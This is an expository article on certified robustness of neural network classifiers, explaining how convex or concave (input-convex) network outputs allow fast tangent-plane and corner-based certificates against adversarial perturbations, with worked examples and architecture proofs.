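# Certified robustness of neural networks from convex and concave outputs

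## What a robustness certificate has to prove

A neural network classifier turns an input (an image, an email, a program file) into a list of numbers, from which it computes a score, called a logit, for each class it can assign. It predicts the class with the highest logit. In 2013 and 2014, research groups around Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy independently showed that deliberately altering an input can change the prediction. Szegedy's group found that the alteration can be too small for a person to see, and named such inputs adversarial examples. Many defences followed. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recount in *Lipschitz Thinking* that these defences often withstood known attacks but later failed against better ones.

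Certified robustness is an attempt to leave that cycle. It replaces testing a classifier against known attacks with a proof that no input within a stated distance of the original receives a different prediction. For most networks, such proofs take a lot of computation. They take very little if the designer constrains the network so that its output is a convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) or concave (dome-shaped) function of the input. Explaining why requires an exact statement of what must be proved.

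### Decision functions, distances and radii

The choice between two classes depends only on the difference between their logits. If an image has a cat logit of 3.4 and a dog logit of 2.1, the difference is 1.3, and the network ranks "cat" above "dog" as long as the difference stays positive. The decision function is the function whose sign determines this choice. A network with two classes often has a single output, and the decision function is then that output minus a threshold.

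The literature mostly uses three norms to measure the stated distance. Each is applied to δ, the list of changes to the input's numbers. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the l2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, and the l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change. For δ = (3, −4, 0), the norms are 7, 5 and 4. The lp ball of radius r around an input contains every input that an attacker can reach with a change whose lp norm is at most r.

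Each norm describes a different kind of tampering. An l-infinity ball lets the attacker change every input number at once, each by a small amount. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs, the benchmarks in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, include radii of 2/255 and 8/255, which let every colour value shift by up to 2 or 8 steps on its scale of 0 to 255. An l2 ball limits the Euclidean size of the whole change, which the attacker can concentrate on a few numbers or spread over many. At a radius of 36/255, one of those in Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), *LipNeXt*, the attacker can change a single colour value by 36 steps, or all 3,072 of them by about 0.65 of a step each.

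The l1 norm suits files. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) represents each byte of a malware file as one pixel with a value between 0 and 1. Rewriting a byte changes the input by at most 1 in the l1 norm, so a certified radius slightly above 10 covers every rewriting of any ten bytes.

A certified radius is a distance from an input within which the prediction provably stays the same. It is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which may be much further away. A certificate only shows that the prediction is stable. Brau and colleagues point out that if a model is confidently wrong at some input, a certificate guarantees that it stays confidently wrong nearby. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified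 at a given radius.

The theorems also concern real numbers, whereas computers round. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lists rounding among several ways in which the mathematical object someone runs can differ from the one they proved something about. Brau and colleagues describe a problem of this kind that Tobler and colleagues found in a published certifier. The certifier had exploitable errors, and in one demonstration it reported 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits as certified at radius 1.58 although adversarial examples lay within that distance. The certificates discussed from here on assume exact arithmetic.

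### The minimum over a ball

Anderson (2024), in *Provably Robust Machine Learning through Structure-Aware Computation*, states certification as an optimisation problem. Let y be the predicted class and i any other class, with logits g_y and g_i, and let X be the ball of inputs that an attacker can reach. The quantity of interest is

p_i = minimum over x′ in X of g_y(x′) − g_i(x′).

If p_i is nonnegative for every i other than y, no other class beats y anywhere in the ball, so the prediction holds. Two logits tie when the minimum is zero, so some definitions require it to be strictly positive. With two classes, there is only one minimum to find.

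For an ordinary network, finding the lowest value of the decision function in the ball is hard. Most networks use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Each unit puts a crease in the decision function, and n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, each with its own linear formula. The resulting function has many separate local minima. An attack algorithm searches by repeatedly changing the input to lower the function's value. If it reaches a negative value, it has found an adversarial example, but if it gets stuck at a positive value, it has proved nothing, because the function may be lower elsewhere in the ball.

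A large margin (the winning logit minus the runner-up) at the original input does not help much either. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 photograph for ResNet-56, a common image network. It is 10.2 at the photograph and falls to zero within an l2 distance of about 0.07.

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding such questions exactly for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so it is widely believed to need exponential time in the worst case. Certification is also difficult in practice, even for networks trained specifically to make it easier. Ladner and colleagues report that one of the best available tools left 2,994 of 60,000 certification tasks on six such networks undecided, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per task. On one CIFAR-10 network, it left 14.33% undecided.

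A certificate needs only a lower bound on the minimum, not the minimum itself. If the bound is nonnegative, so is the minimum, and the certificate is valid. If the bound is negative, the question stays open, because either the classifier is fragile or the bound is loose. Most work on certification seeks lower bounds that are tight enough to be useful and practical to compute.

There are three usual methods. The first limits how steep the decision function can be. A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than K·d (for 3x + 1 the constant is 3), so a decision function with value f(x) > 0 cannot reach zero within a distance smaller than f(x)/K. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid K, but often one so large that the radius is tiny, so designers build networks from layers that cannot magnify a change. The second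 method, randomized smoothing, takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, and the certified radius grows as the vote becomes more lopsided. It works with any network, but it typically takes thousands of evaluations per input and its guarantee holds only with high probability. The third, relaxation, encloses the network's possible outputs in a larger, simpler set and minimises over that set. Where the resulting bound is too loose, branch and bound splits the problem into cases, such as one ReLU unit being on or off, and bounds each separately, though the computation required can grow exponentially. The winner of the 2026 competition, alpha-beta-CROWN, combines relaxation bounds with branch and bound.

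### Convex and concave functions

Another option is to choose the network so that its decision function has no separate valleys to begin with. That is what convexity provides. A function f is convex if no chord of its graph lies below the graph: for any two inputs x and z and any t between 0 and 1,

f(t·x + (1 − t)·z) ≤ t·f(x) + (1 − t)·f(z).

The chord of the convex function x² between x = 0 and x = 2 has height 2 at the midpoint, where the function has height 1. A function is concave if its negative is convex. For example, −x² is concave, and its chords never rise above its graph. Linear functions, with or without a constant added, are both convex and concave.

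A subgradient of a convex function f at x is a slope v for which

f(z) ≥ f(x) + v·(z − x) for every z.

A slope v is a subgradient at x if the plane through the graph at x with slope v lies on or below the graph everywhere. For x² at the point 3, the only subgradient is the ordinary derivative, 6, and the line 9 + 6(z − 3) never rises above the parabola. A function can have many subgradients at a kink. For example, every slope from −1 to 1 is a subgradient of |x| at 0. A convex function that is finite on the whole space has at least one subgradient at every point, so it doesn't matter that the derivative may not exist at a ReLU crease. For a concave function, the tangent plane lies on or above the graph instead.

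The inequality uses the function's value and slope at one point to give a lower bound at every other point. The tangent-plane certificate applies this bound over a ball. It does not need a Lipschitz constant for the whole function. For example, the parabola x² has no such constant because it gets steeper without limit, but its tangent line at x = 3 is still a valid lower bound.

To use the bound one has to know how far a linear function can fall inside a ball, and the dual norm measures that. The dual norm of v, written ‖v‖*, is the largest value of v·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1. Hölder's inequality extends this to changes of any size:

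|v·δ| ≤ ‖v‖* · ‖δ‖.

An attacker who adds δ to the input of a linear function with weights v = (2, −1) changes its output by v·δ. If each coordinate may change by up to 1, the attacker moves both in the worst direction and changes the output by 3, the l1 norm of v. With a limit of 0.1 per coordinate, the output changes by at most 0.3. If instead the absolute changes may add up to at most 1, the attacker does best by changing only the first coordinate, which changes the output by 2, the l-infinity norm of v. The l1 and l-infinity norms are dual to each other, and l2 is dual to itself.

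A few rules make it possible to assemble large convex functions out of small ones.

- A sum of convex functions with nonnegative weights is convex, because the chord inequalities add up. An example is x² + 3|x|. Negative weights spoil this, since they turn bowls into domes.
- The maximum of convex functions is convex. The larger of x and −x is |x|. The minimum generally is not: the smaller of x and −x is −|x|, which is concave.
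- A convex function minus a concave one is convex, because subtracting a concave function amounts to adding a convex one. For instance, x² − (−|x|) = x² + |x|.

The difference of two convex functions may not be convex. For example, x⁴ and x² are both convex, but x⁴ − x² has two valleys with a bump between them at zero. Since a decision function is often one logit minus another, convex logits do not guarantee a convex decision function. A single convex output with a threshold avoids the problem, and so does a convex logit paired with a concave one.

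### When only one class needs protection

A lower bound on the decision function can prove that a positive value stays positive, but not that a negative value stays negative. The tangent plane of a convex function is such a bound, so a certificate based on it protects only one of the two classes. Whether the lack of a guarantee for the other class matters depends on who is attacking and why.

Pfrommer and colleagues argue that in many applications attackers want only one kind of error, so a certificate needs to cover only the class they want misclassified. A malware writer wants the detector to pass malware as clean, and has no use for a clean file flagged as malware. Similarly, a spammer wants spam to look legitimate. They find the same pattern in the filtering of malicious network traffic, the detection of fake news and social media bots, the removal of hate speech, and the screening of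 insurance claims and financial fraud. Anderson, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2023), in *Tight Certified Robustness via Min-Max Representations of ReLU Neural Networks*, add the example of an attacker who may try to make a car's vision system miss a pedestrian, but not to make it see one on an empty road.

The sensitive class is the one the attacker tries to escape. In the asymmetric certification problem that Pfrommer and colleagues pose, the classifier computes a single score g(x) and predicts the sensitive class when g(x) + τ > 0, where the operator chooses the number τ. For each input x that the classifier places in the sensitive class, the task is to find a radius r(x) such that x + δ stays in that class for every change δ with ‖δ‖ < r(x). Inputs in the other class need no certificate, but the classifier still has to label them accurately.

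That last condition rules out a trivial solution. Raising τ moves more inputs into the sensitive class and enlarges the certified radii there. In the limit, the classifier labels every file as malware, with an infinite certified radius and no correct answers on clean files. A certified radius for the sensitive class therefore means little unless the accuracy on the other class is reported with it. To compare methods fairly, Pfrommer and colleagues set τ so that accuracy on unaltered inputs is the same for both classes.

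Security researchers had already exploited a narrower form of the asymmetry. Spammers sometimes use the "good word" attack, appending innocent words to a message to lower its spam score, and some malware detectors have a structure that provably defeats an attacker who can only add material. Those guarantees no longer hold once the attacker edits what is already in the file. Norm balls cover any kind of edit, as long as it is small.

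A norm is a limited measure of how small a change is. Pfrommer and colleagues concede that their malware certificates are mainly illustrative, because a programmer can reorder unrelated instructions and change many bytes without changing the program's behaviour. The assumption about the attacker's motive can also fail. Someone who wanted a competitor's invoices to land in the spam folder would push in the direction that a one-sided certificate leaves unprotected.

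## How convexity or concavity certifies a neighbourhood

A convex decision function lies on or above its tangent plane at the input, and the dual norm of the gradient is the fastest rate at which that plane can fall. The distance from the input to the nearest point where the plane reaches zero is therefore a certified radius.

Pfrommer and colleagues prove this for a slightly larger family, which they call feature-convex classifiers. Such a classifier applies a fixed, simple feature map φ to the input x, then applies a convex function g to the result. It predicts the sensitive class when g(φ(x)) > 0, where g includes any threshold. The feature map must have a finite Lipschitz constant, Lip(φ). In the simplest case, φ leaves the input unchanged and Lip(φ) = 1.

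### The tangent-plane certificate

Let x be an input in the sensitive class, and let v be a nonzero subgradient of g at φ(x). The theorem states that x + δ stays in the sensitive class for every change δ with

‖δ‖ < r(x) = g(φ(x)) / (Lip(φ) · ‖v‖*).

Any lp norm will do, provided that Lip(φ) refers to the same norm and ‖v‖* to its dual. The proof takes three inequalities. The first is the definition of a subgradient:

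g(φ(x + δ)) ≥ g(φ(x)) + v·(φ(x + δ) − φ(x)).

The last term is the change in a linear function as the features move, and Hölder's inequality limits how negative it can be:

v·(φ(x + δ) − φ(x)) ≥ −‖v‖* · ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖.

The Lipschitz constant limits how far the features can move:

‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ ≤ Lip(φ) · ‖δ‖.

Together they give

g(φ(x + δ)) ≥ g(φ(x)) − Lip(φ) · ‖v‖* · ‖δ‖,

and the right-hand side is positive exactly when ‖δ‖ < r(x). The proof needs g to be convex but does not depend on how the designer made it so. If φ leaves the input unchanged, only the first inequality loses anything, because at every length some δ makes the other two equalities. The certificate is then loose only to the extent that g bends upwards, away from its tangent plane.

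The numerator of r(x) is the classifier's confidence at x, and ‖v‖* is the fastest rate at which the tangent plane can fall. Multiplying g by ten multiplies both by ten, so scaling up the output does not increase the certified radius. Adding a constant to g increases the radius because the value rises while the slope stays the same. Raising the threshold τ by 1 therefore adds 1/(Lip(φ)·‖v‖*) to every radius, but reduces accuracy on the other class.

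The feature map that Pfrommer and colleagues use for colour photographs is φ(x) = (x − μ, |x − μ|), where μ is the average colour in the dataset and the absolute value is elementwise. Changing the input by δ changes x − μ and |x − μ| by at most ‖δ‖ each, so the Lipschitz constant of φ is at most 2 in the l1 norm, √2 in l2 and 1 in l-infinity. For a given value and slope of g, the map halves the l1 radius and leaves the l-infinity radius unchanged.

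One gradient gives radii in every norm, but they scale very differently with the size of the input. Suppose the input is a 512-by-512 image, the size of the malware files in Pfrommer and colleagues' tests, and all 262,144 entries of the gradient have the same magnitude c. The denominator of the radius is then c in the l1 norm, 512c in l2 and 262,144c in l-infinity. Pfrommer and colleagues think this is probably why their certificates compare best with rival methods in the l1 norm, since a classifier tends to depend less on any single pixel as images grow, which shrinks the largest gradient entry. Part of the difference between the radii is only a matter of units, because changing every pixel of such an image by 0.01 is a change of size 0.01 in l-infinity and about 2,621 in l1.

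The theorem requires a nonzero subgradient, which excludes only a trivial case. If v = 0 at an input where g is positive, the subgradient inequality gives g(y) ≥ g(φ(x)) > 0 for every y, so the classifier puts every input in the sensitive class and the true radius is infinite. For any classifier that sometimes predicts the other class, the formula never divides by zero. An ordinary network, by contrast, can be flat at an input and drop steeply a short distance away, so a small gradient there does not guarantee robustness.

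### A worked example

Consider two inputs, no feature map, and the function

g(x) = max(0, x1) + 2·max(0, x2) − 1.

At the point (2, 1), g has value 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 and gradient (1, 2). Dividing 3 by each dual norm of the gradient gives the certified radii, which can be compared with the true distances to the nearest point where g is zero.

| Norm | Dual norm of (1, 2) | Certified radius | True distance |
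|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| l2 | 2.24 | 1.34 | 1.41 |
| l-infinity | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The nearest such point is (1, 0) in all three norms. The certificate uses the tangent plane x1 + 2x2 − 1 instead of g, and the two differ when x2 falls below zero. Under an l1 limit, changing only x2 lowers the plane fastest, because the slope is steeper in that direction, and the plane reaches zero at (2, −0.5). At that point g is still 1, because the second ReLU switches off at x2 = 0 and lowering x2 further has no effect on g. From there the attacker has to lower x1 instead, which reduces g half as much per unit of change as lowering x2 did.

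In the l2 norm, the plane reaches zero at (1.4, −0.2), just past the crease, so the certified radius is only slightly smaller than the true one. In the l-infinity norm, it reaches zero at (1, 0), before either ReLU's slope drops to zero, so the certificate is exact. More generally, the tangent-plane radius is exact when g is linear up to the point where the plane first reaches zero.

### Buying a larger radius with computation

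The gap in the l1 row comes from using only one gradient. One can close it by solving the original problem of minimising g(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r. Without a feature map, this problem is convex, so every local minimum is global. A feature map generally destroys the convexity in x, but one can still minimise g over the ball of radius Lip(φ)·r around φ(x), which contains every feature vector the attacker can produce. This gives a valid bound that is never worse than the theorem's.

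If g is a ReLU network and the ball is an l1 or l-infinity ball, minimising g over the ball is a linear program, the minimisation of a linear function subject to linear inequalities. *Input Convex Neural Networks* (Amos, Xu and Kolter, 2017) gives the construction, which it uses to make predictions by searching for the output with the lowest score. A hidden unit computes z = max(0, a), where a is a weighted sum of the original inputs and earlier units. The linear program replaces this equation with two inequalities, z ≥ 0 and z ≥ a. These allow z to be too large, but in an input-convex network later units and the output give every hidden unit a nonnegative weight, so a larger z can never lower the output. The linear program therefore has the same minimum as the network.

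For the worked example, the program minimises z1 + 2·z2 − 1 subject to z1 ≥ 0, z1 ≥ x1, z2 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ x2 and |x1 − 2| + |x2 − 1| ≤ r. At r = 1.5, where the tangent-plane bound has fallen to zero, the true minimum is 0.5. The minimum reaches zero at r = 2, which is the exact distance to the decision boundary. A second program finds that distance directly by minimising ‖δ‖ subject to g(x + δ) ≤ 0. This program is also convex, because the inputs where a convex function is at most zero form a convex set.

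The same replacement fails for an ordinary ReLU network. If a later layer gives z a negative weight, raising z above the unit's true output can lower the objective, so the program needs an extra on-or-off variable for each unit to prevent this. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) notes that such mixed-integer programs find exact l1 and l-infinity distances but scale poorly.

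A linear program is easy in principle but can still be slow to solve. This one has a variable for every unit in the network, and Amos and colleagues considered it impractical for their own use because solvers must repeatedly invert large matrices and make little use of the hardware that speeds up neural networks. Their objection matters less for small networks. Pfrommer and colleagues trained a network with 784 inputs and 250 hidden units to tell handwritten 3s from 8s, and the linear program for a network of that size is small.

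Anderson and colleagues measured how long exact minimisation takes on the same two digits, for a somewhat harder problem. Their decision function is the minimum of 15 convex functions, each the maximum of 15 planes. They minimise it with a single convex program, though one could also minimise the 15 functions separately and take the lowest result. Checking one image at one l-infinity radius took 0.48 seconds on average, and a binary search found the largest radius that passed. The general-purpose verifier alpha-beta-CROWN took 3.67 seconds per check on a small ReLU network of similar accuracy. The tangent-plane certificate takes milliseconds, since it needs one forward and one backward pass through the network.

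### Better planes than the tangent at the input

The plane does not have to touch g at x, so there are options between computing one gradient and solving a full linear program. Any plane that lies on or below g everywhere gives a certified radius, equal to its height at x divided by the dual norm of its slope. In the worked example, x1 + x2 − 1 is such a plane, since max(0, x1) is at least x1 and 2·max(0, x2) is at least x2. At (2, 1) its height is 2, against 3 for the tangent plane, but its slope is also smaller, (1, 1) instead of (1, 2). The radii it gives in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms are 2, 1.41 and 1, which are exact because the plane touches g at (1, 0), the point the attacker is trying to reach.

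*Dual Certified White-Box Inference for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Liu, Hu and Peng, 2026) describes a family of these planes for any input-convex ReLU network. Each hidden unit receives a multiplier between zero and an upper limit set by the units after it, and every admissible choice of multipliers produces a plane on or below g. In the example, the planes are m1·x1 + m2·x2 − 1, with m1 between 0 and 1 and m2 between 0 and 2. Many linear-program solvers keep a set of multipliers as they work. If these are admissible, stopping the solver early still gives a valid certificate, though a smaller one than the optimum. Gradient descent on g does not guarantee a valid certificate, because the lowest value it has found is only an upper bound on the minimum.

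Another option is to collect several tangent planes. The bundle method, which Amos and colleagues review and adapt, starts with the tangent at one point, finds where the resulting bound is lowest, adds the tangent there and repeats. The maximum of the collected planes is a lower bound on g, and it improves with each addition. In the worked example with an l1 ball of radius 1.5, the first bound is lowest at (2, −0.5), where the new tangent is x1 − 1. The two planes together certify every l1 radius below 2, so one extra gradient closes the gap. Amos and colleagues found that the traditional method took too much computation for their purposes, since it can need as many gradients as there are inputs and has to solve an optimisation problem at each step. A certificate is less demanding than their predictions because it needs only a positive bound, so the method can stop as soon as it finds one.

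Exact optimisation over a convex network can also certify more than one neighbourhood. A grid operator has to know whether planned power flows would stay within every line's limits if two lines failed at once. The operator can write down the polyhedron of safe plans, but it has thousands of constraints to check. In *Fast and Reliable N-k Contingency Screening with Input-Convex Neural Networks*, Christianson, Cui and colleagues (2024) train an input-convex network f to screen plans faster, labelling a plan safe when f ≤ 0. Labelling a safe plan unsafe only leads to extra caution, but the opposite error could contribute to a blackout, so "unsafe" is the sensitive class.

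The network never labels an unsafe plan safe exactly when the convex set where f ≤ 0 lies inside the polyhedron of safe plans. To check one constraint a·x ≤ b, Christianson and colleagues maximise a·x over that set, which is a convex problem, and compare the result with b. Their test case, a standard 39-node grid, had 3,613 constraints. If a check fails, they shrink the region that the network labels safe until it fits. They do this during training as well as afterwards, so that the network learns to fill the polyhedron despite the shrinking. The resulting classifiers provably never label an unsafe plan safe, and in tests they wrongly rejected 2 to 5% of safe plans while speeding up screening 10 to 20 times. The slow optimisation happens once, before deployment. The method requires an exact description of the true safe region, which nobody has for malware or photographs.

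### Creases and the choice of subgradient

At an input that lies exactly on a crease of g there are many subgradients, and each gives a valid radius. The radii can differ a great deal. Take

g(x) = max(x1, −2x1) + x2 + 1

at the origin, where g = 1. The first term is a lopsided V, and any slope s from −2 to 1 fits under its lowest point. The subgradients are therefore (s, 1), and the certified l-infinity radius is 1/(|s| + 1). It is 1/3 for s = −2, 1/2 for s = 1 and 1 for s = 0. The last value is the true distance, since g cannot reach zero until x2 has fallen by 1.

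Software computes gradients by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule operation by operation and usually treats the slope of a ReLU at zero as zero. The gradient it returns on a crease depends on how the programmer wrote the function. The V above equals both x1 + max(0, −3x1) and −2x1 + max(0, 3x1), and both are valid input-convex networks. Automatic differentiation returns a slope of 1 for the first and −2 for the second, so the same classifier has a certified radius of 1/2 when written the first way and 1/3 when written the second.

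Liu and colleagues use the same V to show that automatic differentiation can return a slope of 1 at the lowest point, so that a minimisation algorithm fails to stop there. They then show how to recover every subgradient of an input-convex network from the values computed in one forward pass. The procedure assigns a multiplier to each unit, working backwards from the last layer. The multiplier is zero if the unit's weighted sum is negative, the upper limit allowed by the later layers if the sum is positive, and any value from zero to that limit if the sum is zero. Each such assignment yields a subgradient.

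For certification, the best subgradient is the one with the smallest dual norm. Liu and colleagues search the same set of subgradients to minimise learned cost functions, but their description of the set also makes finding the best radius a small optimisation problem. The conditions on the multipliers are linear, so the problem is a linear program for l1 and l-infinity radii and a quadratic program for l2. The only multipliers left to choose are those for units exactly at zero.

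Their result also shows that the software's default, which sets each ReLU's slope to 0 at an input of 0, always yields a true subgradient in an input-convex ReLU network, though not generally the shortest. This can fail in a network with negative weights, even if its output is convex. For example, max(0, x) − max(0, −x) + 1 equals x + 1, but automatic differentiation returns a slope of 0 at x = 0. A certificate based on that slope would have an infinite radius, although the function is negative for every x below −1.

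Few inputs lie exactly on a crease, but many lie close to one, where the tangent-plane radius can change abruptly. In the earlier example, the default subgradient at (2, 0) is (1, 0), which gives the exact l1 radius of 1. At (2, 0.01) the only subgradient is (1, 2), and the radius drops to 0.51, although the true distance grows slightly to 1.01. The plane x1 + x2 − 1, which touches g along part of the crease, gives 1.01 at this second point. Choosing a better subgradient at the input helps only on the crease, but choosing a better plane also helps on both sides of it.

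Creases also make it harder to find the exact minimum by following gradients, because the minimum of a ReLU network often lies on a crease. Liu and colleagues tested several methods on 24 convex functions with minima on creases, using two starting points for each function. Their method, which uses all the subgradients, succeeded in all 48 runs, while two methods that relied on the single slope from automatic differentiation succeeded in none.

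### Concave decision functions

So far, the sensitive class lies where a convex function is positive. Suppose instead that it lies where a concave function h is positive. This happens when someone trains an input-convex network and then wants certificates for the other class, because that class's decision function is the negative of the network's output.

The tangent plane of h gives only an upper bound on h, which may fall much faster than the plane. The plane reaches zero at distance h(x)/‖v‖*, so some input at that distance or closer lies outside the sensitive class. This distance is therefore an upper bound on the robustness radius, and it does not certify that any smaller neighbourhood is safe.

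Concavity does help in another way. Let the attacker's set be a polytope, a bounded shape with flat faces and finitely many corners c1, …, cn. Every point in it is a weighted average of the corners, with nonnegative weights t1, …, tn that add up to 1. Because the chords of a concave function never rise above its graph,

h(t1·c1 + … + tn·cn) ≥ t1·h(c1) + … + tn·h(cn) ≥ the smallest of h(c1), …, h(cn).

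The minimum of h over the polytope is therefore at a corner, so evaluating h at every corner finds it exactly. If all these values are positive, the prediction holds throughout the polytope.

Certifying an l1 ball takes one evaluation at each corner. In d dimensions, a ball of radius r has 2d corners, each reached by raising or lowering a single coordinate by r. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 input numbers, so it needs 6,144 evaluations. Randomized smoothing uses a similar number, but here the answer is certain and exact. To find the largest radius, one can follow the 2d directions outwards. Along each of them, h starts positive and, because it is concave, cannot become positive again after it reaches zero, so bisection locates the crossing. The distance to the nearest crossing is the exact l1 distance to the boundary.

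An l-infinity ball has 2^d corners, since every coordinate can go up or down independently. For the same photograph, that is a 925-digit number. A fast general method is unlikely to exist, because minimising a concave function over a box is NP-hard. An l2 ball is round and has no corners to list. An l1 radius of R implies an l2 radius of R/√d and an l-infinity radius of R/d, but for the photograph these radii are about 55 and 3,072 times smaller than R.

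For example, the function h(x) = 3 − |x1| − 2|x2| has its peak at the origin, where it equals 3. At the corners of the l1 ball of radius r around the origin, h equals 3 − r at (±r, 0) and 3 − 2r at (0, ±r). The second value reaches zero first, so the l1 radius is 1.5. At all four corners of the l-infinity ball, h equals 3 − 3r, so the l-infinity radius is 1. The true l2 distance is 3/√5, or about 1.34, while converting the l1 radius to an l2 radius gives only 1.06. A flat plane at height 3 is one of the valid tangents at the origin, but mistaking it for a lower bound on h would suggest that the classifier can never be fooled.

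For this function, a feature map allows certification with less computation. With φ(x) = (x, |x|), h is linear in the features and therefore convex in them, so the tangent-plane theorem applies. The slope has entries 0, 0, −1 and −2, and the radii are 0.75 in l1, 0.95 in l2 and 1 in l-infinity. The l1 radius is half the true one because of the map's Lipschitz constant, but the l-infinity radius is exact and takes one gradient to compute instead of 2^d evaluations. This feature map does not work for every dome. For example, the function 1 − |x1 + x2| has a ridge running through the region where x1 is positive and x2 is negative. The feature map is linear throughout that region, so any convex function of the features is also convex there and cannot have such a ridge.

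## Building networks with convex or concave outputs

The tangent-plane certificate works for any convex function, so a designer needs a trainable family of convex functions that can still distinguish classes such as cats and dogs. The usual choice is the input-convex network of Amos and colleagues, a feedforward network with restrictions on the signs of some weights and on the activation function. These restrictions make its output convex in the input. The training loss is still not convex in the weights, so training can end in a poor solution.

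### The architecture

Each hidden layer receives the previous layer's outputs and also the original input x. Writing σ for the activation function, the layers compute

z1 = σ(U1·x + b1)

z2 = σ(W2·z1 + U2·x + b2)

and so on up to zL. The output is

f(x) = w·zL + u·x + c.

Every entry of W2, …, WL and w must be nonnegative. The entries of u and the U matrices, which act directly on the input, can have either sign, and so can the constants.

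The activation function must be convex and never decrease. ReLU qualifies, and so do leaky ReLU (which has a small positive slope for negative inputs) and softplus (a smoothed ReLU). The S-shaped functions common in older networks are not convex. The absolute value is convex but decreases for negative inputs, so applying it to a convex function can produce a function that is not convex. For example, applying it to x² − 1 gives |x² − 1|, which has a hump at zero.

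Most networks do not need direct connections from the input to later layers, because a pair of hidden units can carry an input forward using x = max(0, x) − max(0, −x). That formula needs a negative weight, so Amos and colleagues added direct connections to replace it. *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (2026) still uses essentially the same layer equation. Without direct connections, a ReLU version could not compute f(x) = x on the whole line, because its output could never fall below a fixed constant.

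A network with bounded inputs can avoid this limitation. If a pixel x lies between 0 and 1, one hidden unit can carry x and another 1 − x, and later layers can combine them into any linear function of x. For example, −3x = 3(1 − x) − 3, where the weight on the hidden unit 1 − x is positive.

### Why the output is convex

The proof goes layer by layer. A first-layer unit applies σ to a linear function of x, and the result is convex because σ is. Now suppose that every unit in some layer is a convex function of x. The weighted sum a(x) that enters a unit in the next layer is then convex too, as it adds convex functions with nonnegative weights and a linear function of x. It remains to check that σ preserves this. For any inputs x and y and any t between 0 and 1, let m = t·x + (1 − t)·y. Then

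σ(a(m)) ≤ σ(t·a(x) + (1 − t)·a(y)) ≤ t·σ(a(x)) + (1 − t)·σ(a(y)).

The first step holds because a is convex and σ never decreases, and the second holds because σ is convex. By induction, every hidden unit is convex. The output is also convex because it is another nonnegative sum plus a linear function.

A single negative weight can make the output non-convex and the certificate invalid. The function max(0, x) + 4·max(0, x − 1) is convex. Changing the 4 to −4 gives a function that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then falls to −2 at x = 2. The chord between x = 0 and x = 2 has height −1 at the midpoint, below the graph's height of 1. At x = 0.9 the value is 0.9 and the slope is 1, so the formula gives a certified radius of 0.9, but the function reaches zero at x = 1.33, only 0.43 away. Some networks with negative weights are still convex, such as 3|x| − |x|, but one cannot prove this from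 the signs of their weights.

Negating the output of an input-convex network makes the output concave in the input. Equivalently, the designer can keep the hidden layers and require the output weights w to be zero or negative. The same hidden layers can therefore feed a convex logit and several concave ones.

### Why backpropagation gives a valid slope at kinks

The subgradient formula of Liu and colleagues implies that automatic differentiation returns a valid subgradient for these networks. This can also be proved directly, with an argument much like the proof of convexity.

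Backpropagation, the form of automatic differentiation used for neural networks, multiplies together the slopes along each path through the network. For a ReLU unit with weighted sum a, the slope s is 1 if a is positive and 0 if it is negative. At a = 0 any value from 0 to 1 will do, because the line with that slope stays on or below the ReLU's graph:

max(0, a′) ≥ max(0, a) + s·(a′ − a) for every a′.

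Suppose the slopes computed for one layer's units are all subgradients, so each gives a plane on or below that unit's graph. The next layer multiplies these planes by nonnegative weights, adds them to a linear function of x, and multiplies the result by s, which is also nonnegative. Each step keeps the planes on or below the functions they bound, so the next layer's slopes are subgradients too. A negative weight would turn a lower bound into an upper bound, which is why the same software can return an invalid slope for other networks.

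### The convolutional version

Pfrommer and colleagues use a plain input-convex network with hidden layers of 200 and 50 units for handwritten digits and malware files. They use a convolutional one for images of cats and dogs and for photographs of shirts and T-shirts. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. This operation is linear, so the convexity proof still holds if the kernels after the first layer have nonnegative weights.

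The first convolution acts directly on the features and can have weights of either sign. It can therefore detect edges by subtracting one pixel from its neighbour, whereas later layers can only add. Pfrommer and colleagues generally got better results with a larger first kernel. Their cats-and-dogs network has an 11-by-11 convolution followed by four 3-by-3 convolutions, with 16 channels throughout.

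Residual connections replace the direct connections from the input. A later layer with convolution C and input z computes C(z) + z. Adding z is the same as giving it a fixed weight of +1, so the result stays convex.

The network also contains batch normalisation, which standardises each channel and then applies a learned scale and shift. During training, the standardisation depends on the other images in the batch. After training, it uses fixed averages, so batch normalisation only multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another. A negative scale would turn a convex channel into a concave one, so Pfrommer and colleagues keep the scales positive, while the shifts can have either sign.

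### The feature map

For images of cats and dogs, the network receives the features φ(x) = (x − μ, |x − μ|), where μ is the average colour, so the three colour channels become six. This map has Lipschitz constants 2, √2 and 1 in the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms. These are the smallest possible constants, because a change δ that moves no pixel value past its average changes the first half of the feature vector by δ and the second half by δ with some signs possibly flipped.

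Although both features are convex in x, the classifier as a whole need not be, because g is free to decrease as |x − μ| grows. Take a single pixel, write v for |x − μ|, and let

g = |v − 0.2| − 0.1.

This function is convex in the features, but it is W-shaped in x. It equals 0.1 at the average, falls to −0.1 at a distance of 0.2 on either side, and is positive again beyond 0.3. A convex function cannot have two separate valleys, so this one is not convex in x. The composition is guaranteed to be convex only if g never decreases as |x − μ| grows.

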